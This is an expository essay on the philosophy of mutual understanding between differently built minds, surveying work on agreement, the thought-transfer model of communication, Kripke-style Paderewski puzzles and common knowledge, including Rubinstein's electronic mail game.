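# Mutual understanding between different kinds of minds: what it requires

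## What it means for two different minds to understand each other

Two agents have mutual understanding when each understands the other and can rely on the other's understanding. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists all study it, mostly between people, who often share a language. It is harder to describe when the agents have different cognitive architectures. A cognitive architecture is the lasting organisation of a mind: its senses, its memory, and how it represents things, learns and infers. Computer scientists often use the term more narrowly, for computational models of human cognition. Habibi, Ha and colleagues (2025) use it that way in *What Do You Mean?* when they ask how people and AI systems could reach genuine mutual understanding despite their different architectures. The same question arises between a sighted person and a blind one, or between a person and a dog.

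Part of the difficulty lies in the word "understand", which covers several relations at once.

### What there is to understand

In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and note that the relation may change with the target. Understanding a programming language, for example, may differ from understanding a person. When two agents try to understand each other, four targets matter: the signals they exchange, the subject matter of those signals, the other agent's reasons, and what it is like to be the other agent.

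To understand a signal is to grasp what it represents. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* distinguishes this competence with words and their meanings from the kinds of understanding that epistemologists usually study. For example, someone who hears that litmus paper turned red because it was in acid can follow every word and still have no idea why acid turns the paper red. The philosopher Bradford Skow uses this case to argue that a person can know an explanation without understanding the thing explained. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), other philosophers reply that the listener does understand it, though perhaps not very much.

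Understanding a subject means grasping how its parts depend on one another. A common test is whether the agent can say what would have happened under different conditions. In *Being Understood*, Dishaw (2024) describes falling off his mountain bike. He guessed that he had taken a turn too fast but could say little more. The instructor riding behind him could have said whether he would still have fallen if he had ridden slower, taken a wider line, or leaned forward.

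Reasons are a separate target of understanding because an accurate explanation of what someone did can leave them out. In Dishaw's main example, Ava tells her spouse Mia that she has decided to quit her job of twenty years because the work has become dull and she fears that she makes no difference in the world. Mia answers "Noted" and believes every word, but she does not try to see the decision as Ava sees it. In a variant, Mia attributes the decision to a mid-life crisis and can accurately say what Ava would have done if she had been single or only ten years into the job. Mia then understands the decision much as the instructor understands the fall, but she still has not engaged with the considerations that moved Ava.

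On Dishaw's account, Mia understands Ava when she can see Ava's reasons as justifying the decision, whether or not she believes they do. This differs from the view, which Dishaw attributes to the philosopher Stephen Grimm, that an interpreter must take the other person's goal to be good in some way. Dishaw objects with the case of a young scholar who thinks he ought to spend June with his family but keeps wavering because of the work he could get done. The scholar doesn't consider the work a good reason to waver. An older colleague who remembers the pull of ambition can understand him without considering it a good reason either.

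Understanding another mind may also require grasping its experience. A psychologist might describe Abraham Lincoln's beliefs, hopes and fears correctly and still not know how the world looked to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses this case to present a humanistic tradition, from Giambattista Vico in the eighteenth century to R. G. Collingwood in the twentieth, whose members held that one kind of understanding comes only from reconstructing a person's perspective from within. Positivist critics answered that interpreters easily project their own concerns onto others, and that people often live through events they cannot explain. Both objections weaken the case for perspective-taking as a method of explanation, but they leave open whether an experience is something further to understand. Chen and colleagues describe a middle position, in which perhaps only someone who has loved can form an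 adequate internal model of love, but the understanding consists in the model and the feeling is just its cause.

### One-sided, shared and mutual understanding

A modern reader may come to understand Lincoln's reasons, but her understanding is one-sided because Lincoln could never have understood hers. Two strangers who both know why the tides rise and fall have a shared understanding, although neither understands anything about the other. Understanding is shared when both people grasp the same matter in ways compatible enough for their purpose. A sailor and an astronomer share enough to agree on when a harbour will fill, but perhaps not enough to write a paper together on the moon's gravity.

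Mutual understanding requires that each agent understand the other and be able to rely on that understanding. Suppose Mia did see the force of Ava's reasons, and Ava understood Mia's reserve, but Mia kept answering "Noted". They would understand each other, but Ava would have no reason to count on it and would probably keep explaining. How much each must know about the other's knowledge is a question about common ground, which is what the parties to a conversation take for granted and take each other to take for granted.

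### How architectures can differ

Agents with different senses have different evidence for applying a word. Red-green colour blindness affects around 8 per cent of men and 0.6 per cent of women of European descent, according to *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*. People with the condition confuse red with brown, or pink with grey, but can still name colours. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green, which they can only have learned from what other people say. But talk does not convey everything. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which both blind and sighted people ranked elephants and rhinos above cows and bears in size, but only the sighted judged bears larger than cows.

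An agent's body and needs affect what it notices in a thing and what it wants to say about it. The philosopher Samantha Matherne, explaining Martin Heidegger's view of understanding, uses the example of a martini, which a person sees from the start as something to sip, throw, shake or stir. An agent without thirst or hands could perceive the same glass and liquid but have no use for those descriptions.

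Species can differ widely in the concepts they have. Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked that a dog may believe its master is at the door, and asked whether it can also believe that he will come the day after tomorrow. Hacker (2015), in *Forms of Life*, defends the related claim that only a creature with a language can hope. Nobody can hope for what they know to be impossible or inevitable, so Hacker argues that a creature must grasp those limits in order to hope, and that it needs a language to grasp them. On this view, a dog waiting eagerly at feeding time is not hoping.

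Concepts also differ between neighbours. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues collected ratings of how similar concepts are and judgements about their features, and inferred that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty distinguishable variants of meaning. Their participants tended to assume, wrongly, that other people shared their meanings. The philosopher Diego Marconi had expected that specialised knowledge would not affect some everyday words, such as "spoon", and that speakers' competence with them would be more or less identical. *Avoiding Conflict*, a 2021 paper on how speakers coordinate without conceptual agreement, questions that expectation, and the result from Marti and colleagues suggests it was optimistic. Mutual understanding also requires people to rely on others to understand them, and they evidently do so in some cases where they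 should not.

Chen and colleagues illustrate differences in the form of representation with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of observed distances. EQUATION computes the distance from the formula d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t the time. On one test LOOK-UP is right for 83 per cent of the inputs and EQUATION for 76 per cent, because the formula ignores air friction. A scientist who equates understanding with performance will say that LOOK-UP understands more, while one who equates it with having the right internal model will favour EQUATION, which represents how distance depends on time. If the table lacks a particular time, only EQUATION can give an answer for it. Two agents can therefore agree on every case so far and still be certain to differ on a new one.

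Two minds can understand the same thing even if they represent it differently. The philosopher John Greco distinguishes the object of understanding from its vehicle, the representation through which an agent grasps the object. For example, one person may understand the layout of Manhattan through a street map, and another may understand it equally well through spoken directions.

Speed and memory matter most when agents have to correct a misunderstanding. An agent that answers in milliseconds may act on a misreading long before its slower partner notices. Memory determines whether a correction lasts. Chen and colleagues describe a trained AI system as "frozen" until it gains access to a changing resource, such as the internet or a person's instructions. If such a system keeps no record of past exchanges, its partner has to repeat each correction at the next meeting.

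### Three kinds of agreement

Two agents agree in belief when they hold the same things true. They agree in interpretation when they take an utterance to mean the same thing, whether or not they both believe it. They agree in practice when they continue to apply words, measure or respond in the same way. People often confuse these kinds of agreement, but each can fail while another holds.

People in an argument normally understand each other's claims but disagree about whether they are true. Chalmers observes in *Verbal Disputes* that two people can disagree over whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer and still agree about what "murderer" means.

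In a story from William James, people argue over whether a man goes round a squirrel. The man walks round a tree while the squirrel moves about the trunk, always keeping the tree between them. He goes round the squirrel if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. The people arguing agree about every movement the man and the squirrel make, and differ only over the phrase. Chalmers adds that both sides may intend the phrase in whatever sense their community gives it, so that it has the same meaning for both and one side is wrong about that meaning. He still counts the dispute as verbal, since it rests on different beliefs about what the words mean. So people may interpret words differently even when the words have the same meaning for both of them.

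Wittgenstein is the main source for the idea of agreement in practice. He held that communication requires agreement in judgements as well as in definitions, and he described the agreement people have in their language as "not in opinions, but rather in form of life". Hacker gives the example of a ruler. Even if everyone accepts that it is one metre long, their agreement means nothing unless they also agree on how to lay it against an object and read off the length. Two carpenters can still agree in interpretation, explaining "metre" in the same words, when one of them habitually lets the tape sag. But agreement in interpretation is not possible if such lapses are general. Hacker argues that if people measured and never got the same result, measuring itself would come to an end.

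Two minds can also agree on an action without sharing all the beliefs behind it. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) describes how participants in legal controversies agree on the outcome of a case, and on a narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on fundamental principle. Such an agreement settles the case at hand but gives little assurance that the participants will agree on the next one, where their principles may support different outcomes.

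Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether people agree in practice or have merely accepted the same words. In 1947 UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, began a survey of thinkers around the world on the foundations of human rights, ahead of the Universal Declaration of 1948. The British poet and art historian Herbert Read replied that words could not pass from one country to another without ambiguity and misunderstanding. The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018) reprints his answer. If Read was right, governments could endorse the same list of rights and then do quite different things.

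### The gardener and the picking machine

A gardener, for example, judges whether tomatoes are ripe by their colour. A picking machine tests their firmness by pressing each one, and displays "ripe" if it yields enough. For several seasons every tomato that turns red also softens, so the gardener and the machine agree about every red tomato. Then a variety arrives that stays green when ripe. When the machine presses a soft green tomato, it displays "ripe", but the gardener looks at the same tomato and says it isn't ripe.

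Until then the two had agreed in practice. Their record did not show whether they also agreed in interpretation, just as LOOK-UP and EQUATION may coincide on every time in the table. The green tomato allows two diagnoses. Perhaps "ripe" means "ready to eat" on both sides, with colour and firmness serving only as tests. In that case they disagree about the fruit, and the gardener's test has misled her. Or perhaps her "ripe" means red and the machine's means soft. Then nothing about the tomato is in dispute, since it is plainly both green and soft, and the quarrel resembles the one over the squirrel. (A machine this simple may have no beliefs in the full sense. For the example it is enough that its display sorts the fruit.)

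There are also two views of what the gardener and the machine would need to understand each other. On the first, they need a fixed mapping, which pairs one agent's signals or concepts with the other's in the same way every time. In that case, the green tomato shows that someone chose the wrong pairing. The gardener should have matched the machine's "ripe" with her own word "soft" from the start, and once she does, the pairing will hold for later varieties too.

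In the other picture, understanding depends on reinterpretation, which is a change in how an agent reads a signal, or in the concept behind it, made in response to the other agent. The gardener might start to read the display differently, or change what she means by "ripe". Someone might also adjust the machine in response to her objections. No pairing has to cover every future variety, as long as each side can revise its reading when a new one causes trouble. The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer held a similar view about people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, nobody can step outside their own outlook into another's, but a person's conception of prayer, for example, may grow or change through engagement with another culture's conceptions.

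Habibi and colleagues draw the same contrast between AI systems and people. They say AI systems typically work with static definitions, whereas a person planning a "good" activity for a friend interprets the word differently depending on whether the activity is meant to celebrate or console. This description fits the picking machine well, but whether it fits an AI system that can hold a conversation is an empirical question.

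## Whether both must have the same thought

The simplest fixed mapping between two minds would pair each of the speaker's thoughts with the same thought in the hearer, so communication would succeed whenever the hearer ended up with the thought the speaker expressed. Valente and Onofri (2021), in *A Puzzle about Communication*, call this the thought-transfer model and trace it to John Locke, Gottlob Frege and Robert Stalnaker, philosophers who otherwise differ widely. If the model is right, agents whose architectures keep them from having the same thoughts cannot understand each other at all.

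### How a thought is supposed to pass between minds

*Do Demonstratives Have Senses?* (Heck 2002) illustrates the model's obvious appeal with an everyday case. A woman is looking for her friend John, and a neighbour tells her, "John has gone fishing." She recognises what the words mean, which is just what the neighbour believes. If she accepts them, she believes it too and stops searching.

Now suppose people also call John "Jack", but she thinks John and Jack are two men. When she hears that John has gone fishing, she does not conclude that Jack has. For Frege, "John has gone fishing" and "Jack has gone fishing" express different thoughts, even though both are about the same man and the same activity. He held that two sentences express different thoughts if a rational person who understood both could accept one and reject the other. Philosophers call this test Frege's Constraint. On his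 view, the content of a thought (what it represents) includes a mode of presentation, which is a particular way of thinking of the object.

### Where speaker and hearer think differently

Heck argues that the model fails for the word "I". Someone who says "I am a philosopher" expresses a belief about herself as herself. Her hearer can believe that she is a philosopher, but he has to think of her as another person. If he thought "I am a philosopher", his thought would be about himself.

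Frege saw the difficulty in his example of a wounded man, Dr Lauben, who thinks of himself in a way that nobody else can. Frege suggested that when Lauben speaks to others he uses "I" in a different sense, perhaps "he who is speaking to you at this moment". Heck replies that this description helps the hearer work out who is meant but is no part of what Lauben asserts. The word "you" works in the same way. If someone tells Bill Clinton "You are a philosopher", a bystander can contradict her by pointing at Clinton and saying "He is not", without mentioning that anyone addressed him.

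Two people could never share the thought that one of them expresses with "I", even if, as a defender of the model might say, the shared thought is an ideal that ordinary conversation only approaches. Heck adds that two people can discuss whether a bottle is half-empty while looking at it from opposite sides. Their thoughts differ by Frege's test, because a rational person who saw both sides might not realise that they belonged to the same bottle.

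Sometimes the speaker has no single thought to pass on. Simpson (2024), in *Communication in the Face of Mismatch*, discusses the philosopher Ray Buchanan's case of two friends preparing for a party, one of whom says, "Every beer is in the bucket." She could mean every beer they bought or every beer in the house, but her friend can understand her even if neither of them has chosen between these. Buchanan concludes that she expresses a type of proposition, and that her friend only has to arrive at some proposition of that type. Hodgson (2018), in *Meaning underdetermines what is said, therefore utterances express many propositions*, holds instead that speakers typically mean many propositions at once.

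People may also draw the boundaries of a concept differently. The psychologist Asifa Majid asked Dutch speakers to colour in the arm on a drawing of a body. Half coloured everything from the shoulder down to the hand, and the other half left the hand blank. Simpson imagines a member of the first group telling a member of the second that he had to keep his arm in a cast for two weeks. The listener assumes the hand was free, but the conversation may still go well.

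Majid's result shows where people stop colouring, but not that they have different concepts. The word may mean the same for both groups, and one of them may be wrong about arms, much as Chalmers allows that "go round" may mean the same to both sides of the squirrel dispute. Externalists, who hold that content depends partly on a thinker's community or surroundings, can defend shared thoughts in this way.

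Abreu Zavaleta argues in *Communication and Variance* that that defence does not help with words whose application shifts from one occasion to the next. Suppose Anna points at a box she wants John to move and says, "That box is heavy." On a scale of heaviness from 0 to 1, she might count things as heavy from 0.7 upwards, from 0.71, or from any of countless nearby points. She and John are about as likely to settle on the same point as two mercury thermometers in the same liquid are to give exactly the same reading. The same problem arises if the boundaries are vague, since there are just as many slightly different vague boundaries. Abreu Zavaleta concludes that for nearly every utterance, no two people assign it exactly the same truth-conditions, the conditions under which it would be true.

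If that is correct, almost all human conversation fails by the standard of the thought-transfer model. The model also gives no reason to think that a person and a machine are less able to understand each other than two neighbours are.

### Peter, Petra and Paderewski

Most of these cases depend on a view of what thoughts are, which a defender of the model could reject. Valente and Onofri therefore construct a puzzle from assumptions that philosophers with many different views accept. They adapt a story by Saul Kripke, in which Peter hears of a pianist called Paderewski and believes that he has musical talent. Peter later hears of a Polish politician called Paderewski. He doubts that politicians are ever musical, so he concludes that this is a different man, with no musical talent. They are the same man, and Petra knows it. At a concert she tells Peter, "Paderewski has musical talent", and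 he agrees. At a political rally she repeats the sentence, and he thinks she is wrong.

The puzzle runs as follows:

1. Petra expresses the same thought at the concert and at the rally.
2. Peter understands her both times.
3. If understanding requires having the speaker's thought, then Peter's thought at the concert and his thought at the rally are each identical with Petra's.
4. Things identical with the same thing are identical with each other, so Peter has the same thought on both occasions.
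5. Peter rationally accepts what he hears at the concert and rejects what he hears at the rally, so by Frege's Constraint he has two different thoughts.

Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other, so at least one of the assumptions behind them is false.

The philosopher Samuel Cumming holds that communication requires a one-to-one mapping between the speaker's mental symbols and the hearer's. Peter has two symbols for Paderewski where Petra has one, so Cumming would deny that Peter understands. Valente and Onofri reply with the case of a modest Paderewski, who overhears his friends praising his talent and assumes that they mean some other Paderewski. He misunderstands them on that occasion, but on Cumming's view he would keep misunderstanding everything they said using his name, even when he knew they were talking about him.

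They also describe a version without names. A man at a party tells Peter, "I have musical talent", and Peter believes him. A few hours later, Peter stands far from the stage at a rally and hears a speaker say the same thing. Peter does not recognise him as the man from the party and thinks the speaker is boasting. Peter knows each time who is talking about himself, first the guest in front of him and then the man on the stage. If failing to recognise the man prevented Peter from understanding him, nobody could understand "I" from a speaker they had failed to recognise. The puzzle also arises with "you" and with general words such as "water", so it does not depend on the privacy of first-person thoughts.

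It is natural to say that Petra keeps a single belief and voices it twice, since she knows throughout that she is talking about one man, but one could instead deny that she expresses the same thought both times. Mark Sainsbury and Michael Tye reject step 5. They think that Peter has one thought and mistakes it for two, as a rational person can. On their theory, concepts are the same if they have the same origin, and both of Peter's concepts of Paderewski go back to the naming of one child. Valente and Onofri answer that this does not work for the party and the rally, where Peter's concepts come from two separate sightings and so count as two by Sainsbury and Tye's own standard.

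Valente and Onofri conclude that the thought-transfer model is the assumption to give up. Their argument is only as strong as the judgement that Peter understands. One might hesitate to say that he does in the concert case, given how wrong he is about Paderewski, but it is hard to deny in the party and rally cases.

### Why the right object is not enough

Even if the hearer does not need to have the speaker's thought, he needs to do more than think of the same object and attribute the same property to it. The philosopher Brian Loar shows this with a case that Valente quotes in full in *On Successful Communication, Intentions and False Beliefs*. Smith and Jones have been talking about a man they see on the train every morning. The same man is giving an interview on television, but neither of them recognises him. Smith says, "That man is a stockbroker", meaning the man on the screen, and Jones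 thinks he means the man on the train. Jones has the right man and the right occupation, but only by luck, and he has misunderstood Smith.

Loar concluded that the hearer must also share the speaker's mode of presentation. This would again rule out the two people looking at the bottle. Heck draws a weaker conclusion from a similar case, in which the bow of a ship sticks out on one side of a building and the stern on the other. A speaker points to the bow and says, "That ship is an aircraft carrier." If neither she nor the hearer knows that there is only one ship, and he takes her to mean the ship whose stern he can see, he has misunderstood her. But he doesn't have to see the bow from her exact position to understand her. Heck holds that a hearer can understand an utterance by thinking about its object in any of a limited range of ways.

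Buchanan explains Loar's case more simply, by saying that Jones fails to recognise that Smith intends to refer to the man on the screen. Valente prefers this explanation, but discusses a variant that seems to count against it. In this variant, both men know that the commuter and the interviewee are the same person, and for hours they have referred to him sometimes by pointing at the screen and sometimes by recalling the train. Jones misses one of Smith's gestures and thinks of him as the man from the train instead. Valente accepts that Jones understands Smith, and tries to explain this by how knowing the identity changes the men's intentions. So a difference in how two people think of an object can matter less when both know that it is the same object.

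Alexander Sandgren's theory, as Simpson presents it, also does without shared content. Sandgren expects the contents of people's beliefs to differ almost always, and requires only that the beliefs be about the same thing. He tests for this by triangulation, a term Donald Davidson had used in his account of interpretation. Each believer has conditions under which he would judge that another belief is about the same thing as his own, and the other belief has to meet only one of them. For example, John and Mary are both looking at a puppy. John thinks it looks like Frege, and Mary thinks it looks like Bertrand Russell. John would count any belief formed by looking at that puppy as being about the same thing as his, so Mary's belief qualifies.

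Simpson notes that a belief formed by hearing the puppy bark could qualify too, which makes the theory attractive for agents with different senses. The gardener could accept that the picking machine's display is about the tomato she is looking at. But the machine has no view about what her judgements concern, so the test works in only one direction. The theory also doesn't specify what "ripe" attributes to the tomato.

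Simpson argues that a single matching condition is not enough. In Simpson's example, Spinoza believes that everything is identical with God, so he counts any two beliefs as being about the same thing. He tells an ordinary man, Norm, that cats are wonderful, but Norm mishears him and comes to believe that *caps* are wonderful. The two beliefs match by Spinoza's conditions, yet Norm has plainly misunderstood. The example is less damaging if the beliefs must match by both men's conditions, because Norm would hardly count a belief about cats as a belief about caps, though Simpson assumes that Spinoza's belief also meets one of Norm's conditions.

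Simpson also argues, more fundamentally, that a person's beliefs about what other beliefs are about must themselves be about something. If the theory uses further beliefs to explain what they are about, it leads to an infinite regress or a circle.

### How similar, and in what respect

Pagin (2008), in *What is Communicative Success?*, observes that people are usually confident they have understood a newspaper or a conversation, but that this does not give them a clear idea of what successful communication is. According to Simpson, Pagin's own view is that the hearer's content must be similar to the speaker's. This allows for ordinary differences in how people apply words. For example, two people can talk about athletes even if only one would count the racehorse Secretariat as an athlete.

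The usual objection to similarity theories is that any two thoughts are similar in some respect. Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore raised it against the relevance theorists Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson. A similarity theory has to explain how similar the contents must be, and in what respect. If it requires too little similarity, every exchange counts as successful, and if it requires too much, it has the same problem as the view that communication transfers thoughts.

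Abreu Zavaleta gives a case in which what a speaker means and what her hearer takes her to mean are exactly as similar in one situation as in another, but similar enough in only one of them. In a row of seven colours, Anna uses "green" for colours 2 to 5, and John uses it for colours 3 to 6. Anna tells John that her house is green and invites him over, and he knows the block but not the address. He goes to the right house if hers is colour 4 and the only other house is colour 1, but to the wrong one if hers is colour 2 and the other is colour 6.

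A similarity theorist can reply that the similarities that matter depend on what the speakers are trying to do. Abreu Zavaleta makes this precise without relying on similarity, by saying that the difference between two contents does not matter for a goal if, in the circumstances, every way of acting correctly on one is a way of acting correctly on the other. On the first street, going to the house with a colour from 2 to 5 is the same action as going to the house with a colour from 3 to 6. The same was true of the gardener and the picking machine until the green variety arrived, because picking the red tomatoes meant picking the soft ones.

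Abreu Zavaleta also holds that communication can succeed in more than one way. Even when John goes to the wrong house, he has learned from Anna that hers isn't red. But if he disputed her claim and she showed him a photograph of the house, he could fairly answer that the colour in it is not green, and their dispute would turn out to be merely verbal. So an exchange can pass on information without helping the hearer to act or allowing the two to have a real disagreement.

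Simpson's own proposal combines similarity with triangulation. The more beliefs the speaker and hearer share about the contents they are exchanging, the more similar those contents are, so understanding may come in degrees. The two Dutch speakers both believe that arms begin at the shoulder, and they agree on where arms are in relation to the rest of the body. That is enough for them to understand a remark about a cast. Norm does not share Spinoza's belief that everything is God, so they do not have enough in common to talk about cats. Simpson leaves open which beliefs count, but suggests they might be the ones relevant to the question the speakers are trying to answer.

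This proposal has trouble with agents whose beliefs never have identical contents. A count of their shared beliefs would be zero, however well they get along. Simpson mentions an option that would help, which is to equate a belief's content with what it refers to. Two agents would then share a belief if they attributed the same property to the same object, no matter how differently they represented either. Another option is to measure similarity without requiring common elements, for example by comparing how the concepts within each mind relate to one another.

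### Whether success can be lucky

Some philosophers think Jones lacks knowledge, since he identifies the right man by luck. Valente and Onofri describe a view, which Onofri has defended elsewhere, on which speaker and hearer only need to know that they are referring to the same thing. This explains why Peter differs from Jones. At the concert, Peter knows that Petra means the pianist who is playing that night, and he could not easily have picked out anyone else. Jones would have been wrong if the man on the screen had been anyone other than the commuter. Agents with very different minds can also meet this requirement, because each can know what the other is referring to without having the other's thoughts.

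Arguments that successful communication requires knowledge usually start from what communication is for. In *Knowledge-Yielding Communication*, Peet counts acquiring knowledge from what other people say among its central functions. Heck similarly proposes that a hearer who understands and accepts what he hears can come to know what the speaker knows. Pagin rejects this starting point, calling the claim that communication exists to transfer knowledge "a piece of metaphysical speculation" in a passage that Valente quotes. He also opposes making reliability a condition of success, which places him among those who think a hearer can succeed by luck.

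Heck offers a way to explain such cases without settling that dispute. If a hearer understands a speaker's claim and denies it, their disagreement cannot be merely verbal. Suppose one person says that Bill Bradley was a great athlete, meaning the basketball player, and another denies it, meaning the politician. Neither knows that the basketball player became the politician. Once each explains which Bradley they meant, both will conclude that they never disagreed. They had not understood each other, although they were talking about the same man. Smith and Jones could have the same kind of argument about the stockbroker.

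Reliability is a weaker requirement than knowledge, and simpler agents can meet it. The picking machine does not know what "ripe" refers to, but the gardener could rely on its display to find red tomatoes until the new variety arrived.

Even if Pagin is right that a single exchange can succeed by luck, mutual understanding cannot rest on luck, because each agent has to be able to rely on the other. Smith cannot rely on Jones in this way. If Smith adds that the man looks nervous in front of the cameras, Jones will think of the man on the train and won't know which cameras Smith means.

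## What makes understanding mutual

Suppose a Danish woman and a Portuguese woman share a workshop. Each has privately learned to follow the other's language and assumes the other has not done the same. They talk all day in their own languages and understand each other's remarks, but when one nods, the other takes it for politeness. Neither would shout a warning in her own language and trust the other to get out of the way. Their understanding is not mutual, because each believes the other does not understand her. For it to be mutual, they would need to know something about each other's understanding, and philosophers disagree about how much.

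### Why one more level never seems enough

A misunderstanding can also arise when one person is wrong about what the other knows. Clark and Marshall, in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*, show this with several versions of a story in which Ann asks Bob, "Have you ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight?" That morning they read in the newspaper that the Roxy was showing *A Day at the Races*, but a later edition corrects this to *Monkey Business*. If only Ann sees the correction, Bob will think of the wrong film, so she needs to know that he knows about the change.

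But that is not enough. Suppose Bob reads the correction and circles it in red, and Ann later finds his circle. She now knows that he knows about the correction, but he can't know that she does. He will probably take her to mean *A Day at the Races*, because he thinks she still expects it. In another version, Ann marks the correction in blue pencil and secretly watches Bob notice her mark. Now she knows that he knows that she knows. But Bob doesn't know she was watching, so he thinks she still believes that he expects *A Day at the Races*, and he may take her question to be about that film. Clark and Marshall add another level with a mirror, and give a method for constructing such a story for any finite number of levels.

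They conclude that Ann and Bob need common knowledge. Two people have common knowledge of a fact if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. In symbols, let M¹p mean that both know p, and let Mⁿp mean that both know Mⁿ⁻¹p. Then p is common knowledge if Mⁿp is true for every n.

The philosophers David Lewis and Stephen Schiffer had already arrived at this series while working on other problems. Lewis held that people follow a convention only if they have correct beliefs about one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates his reasoning with Liz and Robert, who lose each other in a department store and both go to the second floor. If each expects the other to go there mindlessly, like an automaton, they will meet, but only because of their false beliefs. Even if each knows that the other is thinking, Liz may falsely believe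 that Robert takes her for an automaton, and similar mistakes are possible at every further level.

Schiffer wanted to repair Paul Grice's definition of meaning. Grice had proposed, roughly, that a speaker means something by an utterance if he intends it to affect his audience by getting them to recognise that very intention. Clark and Marshall recount how other philosophers found counterexamples that called for small repairs. Schiffer showed that someone could always devise another counterexample unless the definition required common knowledge.

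Common knowledge also explains how people can learn something from an announcement of a fact they all already know. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, several people eat spare ribs, and two of them get sauce on their faces. Nobody can see their own face, but everyone can see at least one messy face. The cook announces that at least one person is messy, and says he will keep ringing a bell until the messy people have wiped their faces. Nobody moves at the first ring. Each messy diner then realizes that her own face must be messy, because otherwise the other would have seen only clean faces and reached for a napkin at once. Both wipe their faces at the second ring. They could not have worked this out without the announcement, because neither knew whether the other knew that anyone was messy.

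### Messages that may be lost

Two agents cannot reach common knowledge by confirming each other's messages if any message might fail to arrive. Lederman (2017) discusses an example, the coordinated attack problem, in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*. Two generals are camped on hilltops on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will suffer a catastrophic defeat. They can communicate only by sending messengers through the enemy camp. If North's message arrives, South knows the plan, but North does not know that South knows. South can send a confirmation, but then South does not know whether it arrived. Each further message that arrives adds a level of knowledge, but the sender of the last one never knows whether it arrived.

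The economist Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game lets us calculate the effect of this doubt. Lederman (2017) gives a simple version in *Common Knowledge*, with two players, Row and Column, who each choose A or B. A fair coin decides whether they play a bad game or a good one. In the bad game, anyone who chooses B loses 2 points. In the good game, both players gain 1 point if both choose B, but a player who chooses B alone loses 2. Choosing A always gives 0.

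Only Row sees the coin. If it selects the good game, Row's computer sends Column an email, and from then on each computer automatically answers every message it receives. Suppose that one message in ten gets lost. The players then reason as follows:

1. In the bad game, Row chooses A, because B can only lose points.
2. If Column has received nothing, either they are in the bad game (probability 1/2) or they are in the good game and the first message got lost (1/2 × 1/10 = 1/20). The bad game is ten times as likely, so B would give Column at most (10/11 × −2) + (1/11 × 1), or about −1.73 points on average. Column chooses A.
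3. If Row has sent the first message and received no answer, either that message got lost (1/10) or Column's answer did (9/10 × 1/10 = 9/100). It is slightly more likely that the first message got lost, and in that case Column has received nothing and chooses A. B would give Row at most (10/19 × −2) + (9/19 × 1), or about −0.58 points. Row chooses A.
4. If Column has received the first message and answered it, but heard nothing more, Column knows that they are in the good game. But Column's answer is slightly more likely to have gone missing than Row's next message. If the answer did go missing, Row chooses A, by step 3. So Column chooses A.

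The same reasoning applies after every later message, so both players choose A no matter how many messages arrive. They could both choose B if they had common knowledge that they were in the good game.

The confirmations are part of the trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a result by Dov Monderer and Samet that players can sometimes coordinate if the computers send no replies. With the numbers above, Column could choose B whenever the single message arrived. Row would then gain (9/10 × 1) − (1/10 × 2) = 0.7 points on average by choosing B in the good game. Monderer and Samet explain this with common p-belief, which replaces knowledge at each level with a belief of at least probability p. So two agents can coordinate without certainty, as long as each is confident enough about what the other believes.

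Even with the confirmations, it is hard to believe that the players should always choose A. Lederman imagines the generals explaining to their queen that seventeen messages were not enough, and cites experiments on close variants of the problem in which many people do attack. He attributes the conclusion that the generals should not attack to the assumption that they commonly believe each other to be rational. Without it, a general who has received several messages can reasonably think that any sensible person would attack by now, and so attack. Rubinstein himself noted that the players can coordinate on B if they know that the exchange will stop after a fixed number of messages. Everyday exchanges always have some such limit, so we can learn little about ordinary conversation from his result.

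### Public events and common ground

Clark and Marshall point out that if Ann had to check every level, she would never finish, yet people refer to things within seconds. Lewis's answer begins with a public event. Suppose Ann and Bob read the late edition together. This gives each reason to believe that the film is *Monkey Business* and that both are reading the correction. If each knows that the other draws the same conclusions from the same evidence, Ann has reason to believe that Bob has reason to believe that the film is *Monkey Business*. She also has reason to believe that he has reason to believe the same about her, and so on. Neither has to think this through, because the series consists of reasons they have, not steps in their reasoning. Lewis later regretted the term "common knowledge", since what people have reason to believe may be false, as the late edition could be.

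The psychologist Herbert Clark objected that common belief would require "an infinitely large mental capacity". In *Uncommon Knowledge*, Lederman (2017) replies that he knows there is not exactly one unicorn, not exactly two, and so on for every number. If it is easy to know infinitely many things about unicorns, the fact that common belief involves infinitely many beliefs is not in itself an objection.

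Robert Stalnaker relaxes a different requirement by defining common ground as what the parties accept for the purposes of the conversation, whether or not they believe it. For example, an atheist and a Christian can discuss how Noah fed the animals. This definition suits agents with very different beliefs, but it keeps the infinite series, because each party must also take the other to accept the same things, and so on. Stalnaker argues that an infinite series is easier to represent than one that stops after six levels. Lederman finds this idea of representation obscure, and notes that philosophers have offered few arguments that common ground requires common knowledge rather than something weaker.

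Lederman also doubts that people ever have common knowledge. In his main example, Roman and Columba are on a game show and can both see a toy sailboat with a mast 300 cm tall. If both press a button, they win money as long as the mast is taller than 100 cm, which it obviously is. But things can look slightly different to different people. If the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman, then for all he knows it looks 299 cm tall to Columba. If it did, then for all she knew it would look 298 cm tall to him. After two hundred steps, the height reaches 100 cm. So although both know that the mast is taller than 100 cm, a long enough chain of "Roman knows that Columba knows that Roman knows" this is false, and they don't have common knowledge of it. If they knew that Columba judged heights much less precisely, each step would be larger and it would take fewer steps to reach 100 cm.

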